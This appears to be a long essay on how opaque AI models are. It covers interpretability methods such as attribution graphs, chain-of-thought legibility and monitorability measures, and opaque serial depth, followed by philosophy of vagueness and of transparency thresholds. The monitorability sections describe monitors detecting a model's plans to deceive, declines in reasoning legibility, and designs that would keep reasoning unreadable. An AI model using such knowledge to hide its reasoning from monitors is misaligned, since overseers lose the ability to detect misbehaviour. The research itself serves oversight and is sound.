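Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, traces internal computation with *attribution graphs*. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, describe how to make one for a single prompt and a single output token:

1. **Train a stand-in.** A second network learns to reproduce what the model's neurons do, using units called *features*. Training keeps most features inactive at any moment, and many of them turn out to represent something a person can name, such as Texas. The largest stand-in for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from 2024, has 30 million features, of which about 235 are active for each token.
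2. **Fill the gaps.** The stand-in is not a perfect copy. The researchers add the missing amounts as *error nodes*, which nobody can interpret, so that the output matches the model's exactly. They also copy the model's attention patterns for this prompt and hold them fixed.
3. **Trace the influences.** The input to each feature is now a simple sum of contributions from earlier features, the words of the prompt and the error nodes. If an earlier feature has activity *a* and the connection has weight *w*, its contribution is *a* × *w*. The graph has a node for each feature and an arrow for each contribution.
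4. **Prune the graph.** Even a short prompt can produce millions of arrows, so a program removes the nodes and arrows that have little influence on the output.
5. **Name the parts.** People look at passages of text that activate each feature, label it and group it with similar ones.
6. **Test the result.** The researchers suppress or swap features in the original model and check whether its output changes as the graph predicts.

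For example, Lindsey and colleagues asked Haiku for the capital of the state containing Dallas, and it answered Austin. In the graph, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for "capital" to produce the answer. The graph also showed a shortcut that bypassed Texas. When the researchers replaced the Texas features with California ones, the model answered Sacramento. They could therefore say what would have happened if one step had been different, which is one of the abilities that Hills includes in understanding why.

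### How much does a graph explain?

Ameisen and colleagues use two scores for how much of a graph is readable. Suppose an output gets 90% of its input from one feature and 10% from an error node. The feature gets 60% of its own input from the words of the prompt and 40% from another error node. The *replacement score* is the share of influence that readable paths carry from the prompt to the output, in this case 0.9 × 0.6 = 54%. The *completeness score* averages the readable share of each node's inputs, with more weight on the nodes that matter most, so partly readable paths still count. Here it would be between 60% and 90%.

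For one real prompt, the replacement score was 0.61 and the completeness score was 0.80. With a simpler stand-in, in which each feature could contribute to only one layer, the same prompt scored 0.37 and 0.78. The language model was the same in both cases, so these scores depend on the quality of the stand-in as well as on the model. On Beisbart's definition, a better stand-in helps people overcome a model's opacity without making the model less opaque.

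This also makes it hard to compare models. The best stand-in for a small 18-layer research model reproduced the work of that model's neurons with an average error of about 11.5%, compared with 21.7% for Haiku. Haiku's computation may be harder to put into readable terms, or Haiku may need a larger stand-in.

Pruning makes a graph easier to read, but the reader then sees less of what produced the output. Ameisen and colleagues give these figures for one prompt:

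| Nodes left in the graph | Completeness score |
|---|---|
| 236 | 0.87 |
| 137 | 0.83 |
| 55 | 0.70 |
| 27 | 0.58 |

This is the closest anyone has come to drawing an effort curve for a language model's internal computation, although the number of nodes is only a proxy for effort and the score is only a proxy for understanding. A reader has to study nearly nine times as many nodes to raise the score from 0.58 to 0.87.

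### What the scores leave out

Both scores are shares of the influence on one output token for one prompt, and the researchers calculate them treating the model's attention as given. A graph can therefore score well but leave out the workings of attention, which are sometimes what most needs explaining. Ameisen and colleagues gave Haiku a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended. The graph traced the answer, B, to a feature that is active on the correct option, but it did not show how the model had identified 1945 as correct. They found many prompts for which this gap made their graphs "essentially useless".

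The stand-in may also reach the model's output by a different route. When the researchers tested this by making the same changes in both, the effects were reasonably similar one layer later, but the differences grew considerably over further layers. Without error nodes to correct it, the largest stand-in for the 18-layer model matched the model's most likely next token only half the time. That test used only tokens the model predicted correctly but with less than 80% confidence, so it left out the easiest cases.

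Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They add that this is difficult to quantify, and that even the successful graphs captured only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. The figure is the share of prompts, chosen by the team, for which the team judged the insight satisfying, not the share of the model that people understand.

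*Tracing Computation Density in LLMs* (Kervadec, Lysova and colleagues, 2026) examines how much of a model's computation is needed to approximate its output. In a variety of models, the researchers found that a small part of the computation, mostly from the early layers, could reproduce the tokens the full model ranked most likely to come next. This could give researchers less to study, but that part may still be hard to understand.

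### Words the model has not written

Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic have since found a way to read some of a model's internal contents as ordinary words (*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, 2026). For each token in the vocabulary, they look for the internal pattern that makes the model more likely to write that token, either immediately or later in the text. They average over 1,000 prompts to find patterns that work across contexts. They can then describe the state of a layer with a short list of words.

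In one test, researchers told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to work out 3² − 2 silently while copying a sentence about a painting. Partway through the word "crookedly", the lists included "nine" and, at deeper layers, "seven". Neither number was in the text. In another test, they asked the model to think of a sport and then name it. The word "soccer" was on the list just before the model answered. When they replaced the pattern for soccer with the one for rugby, the model said it had thought of rugby.

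About 25 of these word patterns are active at a time in the middle layers, and together they never account for more than 10% of the variance (how much the numbers vary) in the model's internal activity. But variance is a poor measure of importance, so researchers may be able to read more than a tenth of what the model is doing. Gurnee and colleagues split the internal patterns for various concepts into a part made of these word patterns, with 6–7% of the variance, and a remainder. They then tried to change the model's answer by swapping each part. Swapping the word-pattern part moved the new answer into the model's top five in 59% of trials, compared with 5% for the remainder.

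The readable part contributes more to some tasks than to others. When the researchers removed the strongest word patterns from a wide range of layers, the model's accuracy on questions that need two steps of reasoning fell almost to zero, but its scores on multiple-choice questions and on judging whether a text is positive or negative hardly changed. People may therefore learn a lot from the lists about how a model reached a conclusion in several steps, but probably little about how it handles grammar.

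A list of words is far from an explanation, because it gives intermediate results, such as "nine" and then "seven", but not how the model squared three or subtracted two. The method also finds mostly concepts that fit into a single token, and it produces almost only noise in about the first third of the layers. Gurnee and colleagues do not claim that all of a model's strategic reasoning goes through these patterns.

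### Can a reader follow the written reasoning?

Many models write out their reasoning, called a *chain of thought*, before they answer. This seems to offer a much easier way to understand them, since anyone who knows the language can read it.

Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, score written reasoning for legibility and coverage, each from 0 to 4. *Legibility* is whether the person who asked the question can follow the reasoning without help. *Coverage* is whether the text contains all the reasoning they would need to reach the same answer. A text can score well on one and badly on the other. Their example is a question, asked in English, about a right-angled triangle with short sides of 3 and 4, for which the model correctly gives the longest side as 5.

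| What the model writes before its answer | Legibility | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Pythagoras's theorem and all the arithmetic, in English | 4 | 4 |
| The same reasoning in German | 0 | 4 |
| Only that it must find the square root of 25 | 4 | 2 |
| Gibberish | 0 | 0 |

Another language model does the scoring. Emmons and colleagues at Google DeepMind use only hard problems, because on an easy one the written reasoning may just be a justification added to an answer the model could have reached without it. They also leave out wrong answers, so that confused attempts do not lower the score. A model can explore a mistaken idea at length and still get full marks, as long as the reasoning it needed is there and a reader can follow it.

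They tested five models and then repeated the scoring with a second rater. These are the average scores as percentages of the maximum:

| Model | Legibility (rater: Gemini 2.5 Pro) | Legibility (rater: Gemini 2.5 Flash) | Coverage (rater: Gemini 2.5 Pro) | Coverage (rater: Gemini 2.5 Flash) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 99.8 | 99.7 | 99.4 | 99.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 99.9 | 99.9 | 97.9 | 98.0 |
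| GPT-OSS 120B | 99.7 | 99.6 | 96.7 | 96.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 99.2 | 97.8 | 98.1 | 97.0 |
| Qwen3 235B | 97.3 | 93.6 | 95.3 | 94.0 |

Coverage is an average of ratings on a five-point scale, where a text that contains "most, but not all" of the necessary steps gets 3 out of 4, or 75%. A coverage of 95% therefore does not mean that the model wrote down 95% of its reasoning.

Emmons and colleagues consider the differences between the models mostly negligible, and the results support this. Changing the rater lowered Qwen3's legibility score by 3.7 points, more than the 2.6 points separating the best and worst models under the first rater. The legibility ranking stayed the same, but Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-R1 swapped places for coverage. The models also solve different problems, so each average comes from a different set of answers. Emmons and colleagues acknowledge that a more capable rater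 may find a missing step too obvious to mention. A text could therefore get a higher score without being any easier for a human to read.

### Why the answer is right and why the model gave it

Even perfect scores would not show that a model is transparent. Opacity concerns why a model produced an answer, and a mathematician who follows a proof in the model's written reasoning may learn only why the answer is correct. When Haiku adds 36 and 59, for example, some of its features produce a rough estimate of the sum while others look up that 6 and 9 give a last digit of 5. Someone reading the written sum would not learn about either process.

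Emmons and colleagues accept that they do not measure whether a model's written reasoning matches its internal process, because nobody can read that process well enough to check. They argue that a model cannot solve sufficiently hard problems without writing down intermediate steps, so the text must be part of the computation. Gurnee and colleagues found some independent support for this. Removing the internal word patterns harmed Sonnet 4.5's results on a mathematics test much less when the model wrote out its working than when it answered directly. The model seems to use the written text to store what it would otherwise have to keep in its internal activity.

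The argument is weaker for easy tasks, and what counts as easy changes as models improve. A problem that one model needs a page of reasoning to solve may take its successor only a line. The scores also come from another model's ratings rather than from tests of what readers could do with the text, like those in the experiments on flat prices.

### Monitorability

Researchers at OpenAI have argued for judging a model's written reasoning by its *monitorability*, which is whether a monitor, either a person or another model, can use it to detect misbehaviour. This is a narrower aim than understanding why the model produced an output. A monitor that reads a plan to deceive the user can raise an alarm without understanding anything else about the answer. Someone could also understand most of a long answer and still miss the one sentence that reveals misbehaviour.

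When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, its *Safety overview* (2026) reported that the model was less monitorable than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes the more detailed model card, which calls the decrease "substantial" and puts Astra significantly below Sol at most output lengths. The two models may be about equally monitorable at some lengths.

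A model can become harder to monitor without behaving worse. OpenAI also found that Astra stayed within its permissions better than Sol did, and its findings on monitorability came largely from tests designed to stress monitoring. But if a model's reasoning becomes less informative, people have less evidence about why it behaves well, and they may have to rely more on methods that examine its internals.

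### How long can a model compute without writing anything readable?

Another measure, *opaque serial depth*, is based on the structure of the model instead of its text. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen et al., 2026) defines it as the length of the longest chain of computation between two points that people can read. For a chatbot, these points are the tokens of its input and output. The measure counts only steps that have to happen one after another. For example, adding 1,024 numbers takes 1,023 additions, but a computer can do them in ten rounds by adding the numbers in pairs, then adding the results in pairs, and so on. The sum therefore has a depth of 10.

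In an ordinary language model, the depth is roughly proportional to the number of layers. The model can do only a limited number of steps in sequence before it writes the next token, so long reasoning has to pass through written tokens. The depth is therefore an upper limit on how much step-by-step reasoning a model could do without writing it down, but it does not measure how much the model actually does.

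The result depends heavily on what counts as readable. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) compares DiffusionGemma, which produces text by revising a draft in several passes, with a Gemma 4 model that writes one token at a time. If people can read the intermediate drafts, the upper bound on depth is 23,571 steps for DiffusionGemma, about 11% more than the 21,235 for Gemma 4. If they cannot, DiffusionGemma's depth grows roughly in proportion to the number of passes, which is usually between 12 and 16 but can be as high as 48.

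Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026) at the research organisation Redwood Research propose a more specific rule for which points in a model's computation count as readable. A point qualifies only if the model first learned to produce human-understandable material there, such as text or code, and its developers have not since added new kinds of output or made the model treat the output as another type of data. Developers can apply this rule before they train a model, which is a great advantage over testing the finished product. *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* finds that opaque serial depth has grown slowly in open-weight models. It could rise sharply if developers adopted designs in which a model passes its internal numbers back to itself instead of writing words.

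The drawback of this early assessment is that the measure ignores most of what happens in training. If later training makes a model's reasoning illegible, the model's depth stays the same. Sheffield and colleagues quote OpenAI's chief scientist as saying that the depth of the company's current leading models, including Astra, is "within a factor of two of GPT-4". The statement does not compare Astra with Sol, but it shows that a model can become harder to monitor without an enormous increase in depth. Depth is also a poor guide to how hard the individual steps are to understand. Two models could have the same depth even if researchers could read most of the features in one and almost none in the other.

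### Levels without pass marks

Emmons and colleagues recommend that developers measure legibility and coverage before releasing a model, so that they have a baseline for noticing a decline, but do not say what score would be too low. They advise against training models to score well, because the scores might then stop reflecting legibility and coverage. Sheffield and colleagues ask developers to track and report depth. OpenAI's chief scientist has given a rough level for depth but did not say what level would be too high.

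OpenAI's overview of Astra uses a named threshold, "Critical", for cyber capabilities and describes the stronger protections that OpenAI introduced because Astra had reached it. The overview gives no minimum for monitorability, but compares Astra with the previous model, Sol. This comparison can show that monitorability is falling, but not whether enough is left. Several modest decreases in a row could make written reasoning useless to a monitor, even if none looked alarming by itself.

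## How does a degree of opacity become a yes-or-no verdict?

To decide whether people understand a system well enough, we need a rule that turns a degree of opacity into a yes or a no. Ranking systems or tracking a score over time is not enough. Beisbart proposes that something is opaque "full stop" if it is more opaque than a standard set by the context, but he doesn't say how the context sets it.

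### "Tall", "wet" and "full"

Many ordinary words turn a degree into a yes-or-no verdict. Linguists think that an adjective like "tall" places things on a scale, and that calling something tall means it meets a standard on that scale. Kennedy and McNally explain this view in *Scale Structure, Degree Modification, and the Semantics of Gradable Predicates*.

The standard for calling something "tall" or "expensive" depends on the context, and often on what is normal for similar things. The Mars Pathfinder mission was cheap compared with similar NASA missions. But it would count as expensive in a conversation about things named "Pathfinder", which might include compasses and mountain bikes.

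For "wet" and "full", the standard is an end of the scale. A table is wet if there is any water on it, and a glass is full, strictly speaking, only if it can hold no more. Kennedy and McNally support this distinction by looking at which statements follow from which:

| Word | Standard | What follows from a comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Wet | Any amount at all | If the floor is wetter than the table, the floor is wet |
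| Tall | More than the context requires | If Ann is taller than Ben, either of them may or may not be tall |
| Full | The greatest possible amount | If one glass is fuller than another, the other is not full |

It is a contradiction to say that your hands have some water on them but are not wet, whereas a boy can be a normal height for his age without being tall.

People often use end-of-scale words loosely, for example when they call a large theatre empty although a few people are in it. Kennedy and McNally suggest that such statements are strictly false but close enough to the truth for the occasion. If somebody offers you another beer because your glass is empty, you can joke that it still has a few drops in it. The joke works because "empty" strictly means completely empty.

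### What kind of word is "opaque"?

Visual Thesaurus' *Language Lounge*, which explains this research to general readers, lists "opaque" among the adjectives whose scales have both a lower and an upper end. This seems right, because "slightly opaque" and "perfectly opaque" both sound natural. According to *Absolute and Relative Adjectives and their Comparison Classes*, "slightly" picks out the bottom of a scale and "perfectly" the top, which is why people say "slightly dirty" and "perfectly clean" but not "slightly tall" or "perfectly tall".

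This doesn't tell us which end sets the standard. The scales for "open" and "full" both have two ends, but a half-open door is open, while a half-full glass is not full. For materials, "opaque" seems to work like "full" and "transparent" like "empty". Frosted glass lets some light through but blurs what is behind it, and most people would call it neither opaque nor transparent.

Kennedy and McNally note that one adjective can have several kinds of scale and standard, so "opaque" may work differently for programs than for glass. If it worked like "full" for programs too, a program would be opaque only if nobody could understand anything about why it produced its outputs, and hardly anyone uses the word that way.

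The word "transparent" can cause misunderstandings for this reason. A company that promises a transparent program may mean the program is easy enough to understand for its purpose, but a customer may take the promise to mean that nothing in the program is hard to understand. A customer who then finds one obscure line of code will think the company has broken its promise, and the company will think he is being pedantic.

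### Two standards and two measures

Under Humphreys's definition, a process is opaque to someone if it has at least one relevant element she does not know, just as a table is wet if it has even one drop of water on it. A process with more unknown elements than another has at least one, so it is opaque.

On Beisbart's definition, "opaque" is like "tall" in that context sets the standard. The corrected formula for a pendulum is harder to understand than the simple one, but that doesn't make it opaque. He has good reason to leave the standard to context, because he defines opacity as a kind of difficulty, and difficulty has no obvious upper end. Kennedy and McNally found no exceptions to the rule that adjectives whose scales have no ends take their standards from context. Some tasks may take no effort, but it doesn't follow that every task that takes some effort is difficult. Prices can be zero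 too, and we don't call everything that costs a penny expensive.

Part of the dispute between Humphreys and Beisbart is therefore about which type of standard to use. They also disagree about what to measure. These are separate choices, and we can combine them in four ways:

| What we measure | Any amount makes a process opaque | Only more than the context allows makes it opaque |
|---|---|---|
| **Relevant elements that someone does not know** | Humphreys's definition | A more lenient version of Humphreys's definition |
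| **Difficulty of understanding why the outcome arose** | A stricter version of Beisbart's definition | Beisbart's definition |

Under the stricter version of Beisbart's definition, even the simple pendulum formula would be opaque, because a student has to make some effort to understand it. Under the more lenient version of Humphreys's definition, a simulation could be transparent to a scientist who did not know a few of its million relevant elements. But changing the standard would not settle the whole dispute. In Beisbart's example, Susan has checked every step of a simulation and knows all its elements, yet he thinks she still does not understand why the outcome arose.

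Humphreys's definition also depends on context to some extent, because somebody has to decide which elements are relevant. Similarly, whether the floor is wet may depend on whether we count the wet patch under the fridge.

### Better than most, or good enough for a task?

A context can set a standard in at least two ways. One is to compare a system with others of its kind, as we do when we call a seven-year-old tall. A program would then be transparent if it were easier to understand than most programs that do the same job.

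Comparing a program with others is a poor way to decide whether people understand it well enough to use it. If every bank used an enormous neural network, the least opaque of them would count as transparent even if no loan officer could explain any of its decisions. A program could also go from transparent to opaque without changing, just because other banks had bought simpler ones.

The other way is to ask what people need to do. Kelp does this for *outright* understanding, which we attribute when we say that someone understands something without saying how well. On his account, someone understands a thing outright if their knowledge is close enough to his ideal for them to succeed, or be sufficiently likely to succeed, at any task about it that the context sets.

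Kelp borrows an example from the philosopher Daniel Wilkenfeld. Primary-school teachers discussing a recent exam may correctly say that someone understands the geography of Scotland, while a committee choosing a professor of geography would have to say that the same person does not. The person's knowledge is the same in both cases, but the committee needs someone who can do much harder tasks. Kelp suggests that for small children, it may be enough to know the answers to a few easy multiple-choice questions.

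Bachmann, in *The Epistemology of Understanding*, also makes the standard depend on the situation of whoever is making the judgement. On his account, a speaker can truly say that someone understands why something is so if that person

1. knows some facts about it,
2. knows how some of these facts depend on one another, and
3. can use this knowledge to solve every problem that the speaker considers relevant, in a way that suits the occasion.

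The first two conditions rule out a person who repeats someone else's solution without grasping it. A loan officer who reads out a reason printed by the program may satisfy the customer, but she does not yet understand the decision. Under the third condition, the speaker need not count every question as relevant, so one awkward questioner cannot make the standard impossibly high.

### Which missing skills can we ignore?

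Another clause of Kelp's rule concerns whether the person *would* succeed if she had the necessary skills and used them in good conditions. He points out that this allows for dyslexic students, who may understand a subject but be unable to do the tasks teachers usually set.

The clause makes sense for reading but causes trouble when applied to climate models. A scientist who works with HadCM3 knows its equations and its starting state. If she could do millions of calculations in her head, she could work out how much the sea would have risen if the modellers had treated clouds differently. Under Kelp's wording, she therefore already seems to understand the model's outcome. Yet nobody has this skill, which is one of the main reasons the model is opaque.

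When judging opacity, we should therefore ignore a missing ability only if it has nothing to do with how hard the system is to understand. A bank can give a blind loan officer an audio version of the program's documents, but it should not assume that she can multiply a thousand numbers in her head.

### Does context also choose what to measure?

Morales Carbonell, in *Understanding Attribution*, thinks that Kelp makes too little depend on context. Kelp measures everyone's understanding by its distance from the same ideal, and the context only determines how close a person must come to count as understanding. Morales Carbonell thinks the context also determines what we should measure. In some situations, it may matter only whether a person's judgements are accurate, while in others the judgements may also have to fit together.

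Suppose Isla knows all about Scotland's rivers and mountains, and Ross knows all about its towns and industries. Isla should pass and Ross should fail if the task is to predict floods, and the reverse if the task is to plan a shopping centre. We can't get both results by ranking them on one scale and moving the pass mark, because the higher-ranked person passes whenever the lower-ranked one does.

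Kelp could reply that his rule already mentions tasks, and that predicting floods and planning shopping centres are different tasks. Morales Carbonell considers this reply but thinks Kelp uses the tasks only to set a pass mark on a fixed scale. He thinks that if the context also limited the *kind* of task, Kelp's account would become a version of his own.

One could instead keep a single measure that includes everything that might matter, and weight each part according to the context. Morales Carbonell objects that this requires a complete list of everything that might matter, and that we would have to assess many things irrelevant to the task. He admits that the two approaches may be equivalent if the irrelevant parts can be removed based on the context. The difference hardly matters to someone writing a rule, because either way she has to decide which abilities count before she decides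 how much of them is enough.

The same choice arises when people follow a method without seeing how it works. Morales Carbonell discusses a remark by the philosopher Hasok Chang that someone who wants to visualise what is going on gains no relevant understanding by simply following an algorithm. If she only wants to derive a prediction, though, knowing how to apply the right tricks is a relevant kind of understanding. Similarly, a loan officer who can predict a program's decisions may understand it well enough to warn customers that the bank will probably turn them down, but not well enough to hear their appeals.

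### Three settings

Kelp, Bachmann and Morales Carbonell are concerned with whether a person understands something. A verdict on a system also has to take into account how hard it was for her to get there, since people can eventually understand some very opaque systems. It therefore needs three settings:

- a **reference reader**, the kind of person whose understanding counts
- a **required level**, meaning what she has to be able to do and how well
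- an **effort allowance**, meaning how much time, training and equipment she may use to get there.

Let h(r, l) be the effort that a reader of kind r needs to reach level l, and let e be the effort allowance. The system is transparent enough if

h(r, l) ≤ e,

and opaque otherwise. Here is an invented example of how many hours two kinds of reader would need to study one scoring program:

| | Predict ordinary decisions | Explain surprising decisions |
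|---|---|---|
| **Loan officer** | 6 hours | 90 hours |
| **Engineer** | 2 hours | 20 hours |

If the rule requires an engineer to be able to explain surprising decisions after 30 hours, the program passes. Changing any one setting can reverse this verdict. The program fails if a loan officer has to explain the decisions instead, or if the engineer has only 10 hours. It also fails if the engineer has to do something that would take her more than 30 hours to learn, such as predicting how the program would behave after retraining.

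People who disagree about whether the program is opaque may therefore just have different settings in mind.

The definitions from earlier sections differ in how many of the settings they fix:

| Definition of "opaque" | Reader | Required level | Effort allowance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humphreys, plain opacity | A particular agent | Knowing every relevant element | None beyond what she has already done |
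| Humphreys, essential opacity | Any agent with the same nature | Knowing every relevant element | Unlimited |
| Schliesser | The person responsible for a decision | Surveying the steps | The time before she must decide |
| Beisbart | An average scientist who has just run the method for the first time | Knowing and understanding why, to an unspecified degree | Unspecified |

Beisbart can leave two settings open for climate models, because these models would count as opaque under almost any choice of settings. But a bank's scoring program may be only moderately hard to understand, so whether it counts as opaque could easily depend on the settings.

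Skill can be counted as part of either the reader or the effort allowance, so a rule should avoid counting it twice. The description of the reader covers what a loan officer knows when she starts, and anything she then has to learn to understand the program counts against the effort allowance. If a rule describes its reader as "a trained loan officer" without saying what the training covers, a bank could make almost any program pass by adding another year of training.

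Kelp's phrase "sufficiently likely" suggests that the required level should also specify how likely success must be. If a loan officer correctly predicts the program's decisions nine times out of ten, that may be good enough for one purpose but not for another.

### Borderline cases

Even with all three settings in place, some systems will be close to the line. If a program that takes 10 hours to understand is transparent enough, surely one that takes a minute longer is too. But if we repeat this step 59,400 times, we have to conclude that a program that takes 1,000 hours is also transparent enough.

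Turning a degree of opacity into a yes-or-no verdict raises a version of the ancient puzzle about how many grains make a heap. The puzzle arises for *tolerant* words, which van Rooij's *Vagueness and linguistics* explains as words that are insensitive to small changes in the things they describe. Humphreys's definition avoids the question of how many unknown elements make a process opaque, because one unknown relevant element is enough. But it can still be unclear whether an element is relevant.

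Some philosophers, known as epistemicists, think that vague words have exact boundaries that nobody can know. If they are right, a program stops being transparent enough at an exact number of seconds. MacFarlane (2019) argues against this view in *How to Resist Epistemicism*. When people speak, they intend their listeners to recognise what they mean. Speakers almost never have an exact boundary in mind, so listeners can't recognise one, and a boundary that neither of them knows can't help to explain how they communicate.

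MacFarlane's main example is a row of eleven apples, ranging from 92 millimetres across down to 52. If someone asks for "the large apple", she treats only the biggest one as large. If she asks for "a few of the large apples", she treats several as large, but she need not have decided where the large ones end. He thinks speakers share a set of limits on where the boundary could be. If they have called the 85-millimetre apple large and the 80-millimetre apple not large, the boundary is somewhere between those sizes. If they then agree that the 84-millimetre apple is large, they narrow the limits without learning anything about a boundary that was already there.

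If he is right, research into the meaning of "sufficiently transparent" will not reveal an exact number of hours, so somebody has to choose one. But decisions about particular programs can narrow the choice. If everyone agrees that a program is clear enough when a loan officer can understand it in five hours, and too opaque when she needs 300, any sensible threshold will be between the two.

This is different from not knowing how hard a program is to understand. If the threshold is 30 hours and nobody knows whether the program takes 25 or 35, researchers can find out by testing more people. But if the threshold is only "a reasonable time" and the program takes the officer 30 hours, more tests won't settle whether it meets the threshold. Fixing a number of hours still leaves some vagueness, because it may be unclear who counts as a typical loan officer or what counts as explaining a decision.

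Adding a middle category, such as "partly transparent", for the difficult cases means drawing two lines, one at each end of the new category. MacFarlane makes the same point against theories that add a gap between "true" and "false". A middle category can still be useful if it has a practical consequence, such as requiring someone to test the program again.

A sharp line is therefore partly stipulated, but some lines are still better than others. Someone sorting MacFarlane's apples for sale could reasonably set the line for "large" at 80 millimetres or, just as well, at 79. A line at 53 millimetres would make ten of the eleven apples large, which would not help a customer who wanted a large one. Likewise, if a loan officer had only ten minutes to understand a program, almost every program would fail, and if she had ten years, almost every program that people can understand at all would pass.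 There may be no good reason to prefer 30 hours to 31, but the rule has to give a number for banks to know in advance whether a program will pass.

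## What should decide where the threshold lies?

Anyone judging whether a system is transparent enough has to choose who should be able to understand it, how well, and with how much effort. A bank, its customers and a regulator will probably choose differently, so they need reasons that could persuade one another. Some philosophers and computer scientists would base the threshold on why a person needs to understand the system or how much harm mistakes would do, and others on the rights of the people affected. Still others think simpler models, good test results or the standards we apply to human beings should decide it.

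### What the reader has to do

A natural answer is that people should understand a system well enough to do their jobs. *Solving the Black Box Problem* (Zednik, 2019) applies this to a system that estimates the risk of a loan. A teller who enters the applicant's details needs to know that the year of birth comes before the month and the day. A back-office employee needs to know that an output of 0.794 means a fairly high risk. The applicant needs to know which facts about her contributed to the decision, and an examiner needs to know whether the system associates a foreign place of birth with risk. The engineers need to know about the variables between the inputs and the outputs, but most of the others do not.

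Páez (2020), in *The Pragmatic Turn in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, also thinks the right explanation depends on the reader. Nobody expects a doctor or a parole officer to become a computer scientist before using a model. How much they can understand depends on what they already know and how much time they have. Páez complains that researchers have completely neglected time. In a large survey of methods for explaining models, he found no experiments on how long people need to understand the explanations. Without them, it is hard to set a sensible effort allowance.

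Nyrup and Robinson (2022), in *Explanatory pragmatism*, turn this approach into a definition. A system is explainable to an audience to the extent that somebody can give the audience information that lets it draw the inferences it needs for a certain purpose. Their main example is a model that predicts whether patients with brain injuries will recover consciousness within a year. It adds up nine weighted facts about a patient, such as age and activity in certain parts of the brain. Nyrup and Robinson think the model is highly explainable to scientists who want to compare it with earlier research. Whether it is explainable enough for a doctor deciding on a patient's treatment is a separate question.

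Somebody still has to choose the purpose. Nyrup and Robinson imagine a model that predicts that a patient will not wake from a coma. Her relatives believe in astrology and want a coherent story about her illness, whether or not it is true. If that is the only purpose, an astrological explanation is a good one. Nyrup and Robinson accept this, but point out that people nearly always want the story to be accurate too, and that giving relatives only a comforting story may be manipulative. They add that their definition does not settle which purposes matter, so people have to argue about that separately.

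This also matters outside hospitals. If an online shop explains its recommendations only to make customers buy more, the best explanation is the one that sells the most, even if it has nothing to do with how the program works. A bank could likewise explain its decisions in order to discourage complaints. *Explanatory Pragmatism 2.0*, by Nyrup, Connelly and colleagues (2026), treats explanation as an interaction and judges it partly by how well it fits the participants' goals. But those goals may conflict, for example when a bank wants fewer appeals and an applicant wants to win one.

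### How much a mistake would cost

Sullivan (2022), in *How Values Shape the Machine Learning Opacity Problem*, argues that people need to understand more when more is at stake. She measures understanding by how many questions a person can answer about what would have happened if things had been different, and the number required depends on the situation. Someone who is recommended a news article may need to know only that similar readers enjoyed it. Someone who is recommended a doctor needs to know more about how the program works, because a bad recommendation could be fatal.

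Personal circumstances can also affect the threshold. In another of Sullivan's examples, Zoe and Thijs use the same housing website, which shows them flats that "users like you" have chosen. Zoe needs a flat urgently and knows that such websites may discriminate by race or nationality. Thijs is in no hurry and does not belong to any of the groups at risk. Sullivan concludes that Zoe needs to know more than Thijs does to understand her recommendations.

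It seems odd that two people could know exactly the same things about a website and only one of them understand it. We could say instead that they understand it equally well, but the one with more at stake needs to understand it better. Higher stakes raise the required level on both views, so the choice between them makes no difference to someone writing a rule.

The stakes determine which way to move the threshold but not how far, which is harder to work out. One way to decide is to compare the burden of providing explanations with the harm from the mistakes they prevent. This is a calculation in decision theory, which the 2025 paper *Explanations are a Means to an End* applies to evaluating explanations.

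### A lender's calculation

Here is an invented example. A lender uses a scoring model and wants somebody to examine each of its decisions. The applicant could read a short letter that gives the main reasons. A loan officer could read a longer report, which also says what would have changed the result, and compare it with the applicant's file. An auditor could reconstruct the whole decision. The lender will pay for only one of these, and each of them leaves some errors uncorrected. The figures are averages per decision:

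| Explanation | Cost of explaining | Expected loss from uncorrected errors | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Letter for the applicant | €0.50 | €6.00 | €6.50 |
| Report for the loan officer | €3.00 | €2.00 | €5.00 |
| Full audit | €40.00 | €1.50 | €41.50 |

The report has the lowest total cost. The full audit prevents slightly more errors, but the lender would pay another €37 per decision to save 50 cents.

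The best choice depends on how serious the errors are. If every error cost 100 times as much as in the table, the audit would be better than the report, with a total of €190 compared with €203. The two totals are equal when errors cost 74 times as much. If errors cost less than five-eighths of the amounts in the table, the letter is the best choice.

The result also depends on whose losses the lender counts. When a model wrongly rejects someone who would have repaid, the lender loses some interest, but the applicant may lose the chance to buy a house. Suppose half of each loss in the table falls on applicants and the lender ignores that half. The lender's total is then €3.50 for the letter and €4 for the report, so the lender will choose the letter. Someone who uses this calculation to set a threshold for the public should therefore include everyone's losses.

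Now suppose that the auditor can examine the model once, for €70,000, instead of starting again with every decision, and that the expected loss stays at €1.50 per decision. The cost of explaining each decision is then €70,000 divided by the number of decisions. If the lender uses the model for 10,000 decisions, the total is €8.50 per decision, which is more than the total for the loan officer's report. The two totals are equal at 20,000 decisions. At 100,000, the audit costs only €0.70 per decision, for a total of €2.20.

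The assumption about errors is generous, because someone auditing the model will not notice that a teller has mistyped one applicant's income. But with 100,000 decisions, the audit is still cheaper as long as the expected loss is below €4.30 per decision. If the lender retrains the model every year and pays for a new audit each time, each audit covers only one year's decisions.

A large lender might therefore set a very high threshold of understanding for its auditor and none for its loan officers or applicants. The letter would cost another 50 cents per decision. If it corrected no errors that the audit had missed, the lender would have no reason, on this calculation, to send it.

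Filling in such a table accurately requires testing how many errors people catch. Clearer explanations do not always help: in the experiments on the prices of flats, people who could see a model's weights were sometimes worse at correcting its mistakes.

### What a lender owes an applicant

Many people would think that the applicant should get her letter anyway. Vredenburgh (2022), in *The Right to Explanation*, defends this view. She argues that people have a strong interest in *informed self-advocacy*, which includes three abilities:

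- telling decision makers about one's interests and values, for example when they are writing the rules
- planning one's behaviour so as to meet the rules
- holding decision makers to account for mistakes and unfairness.

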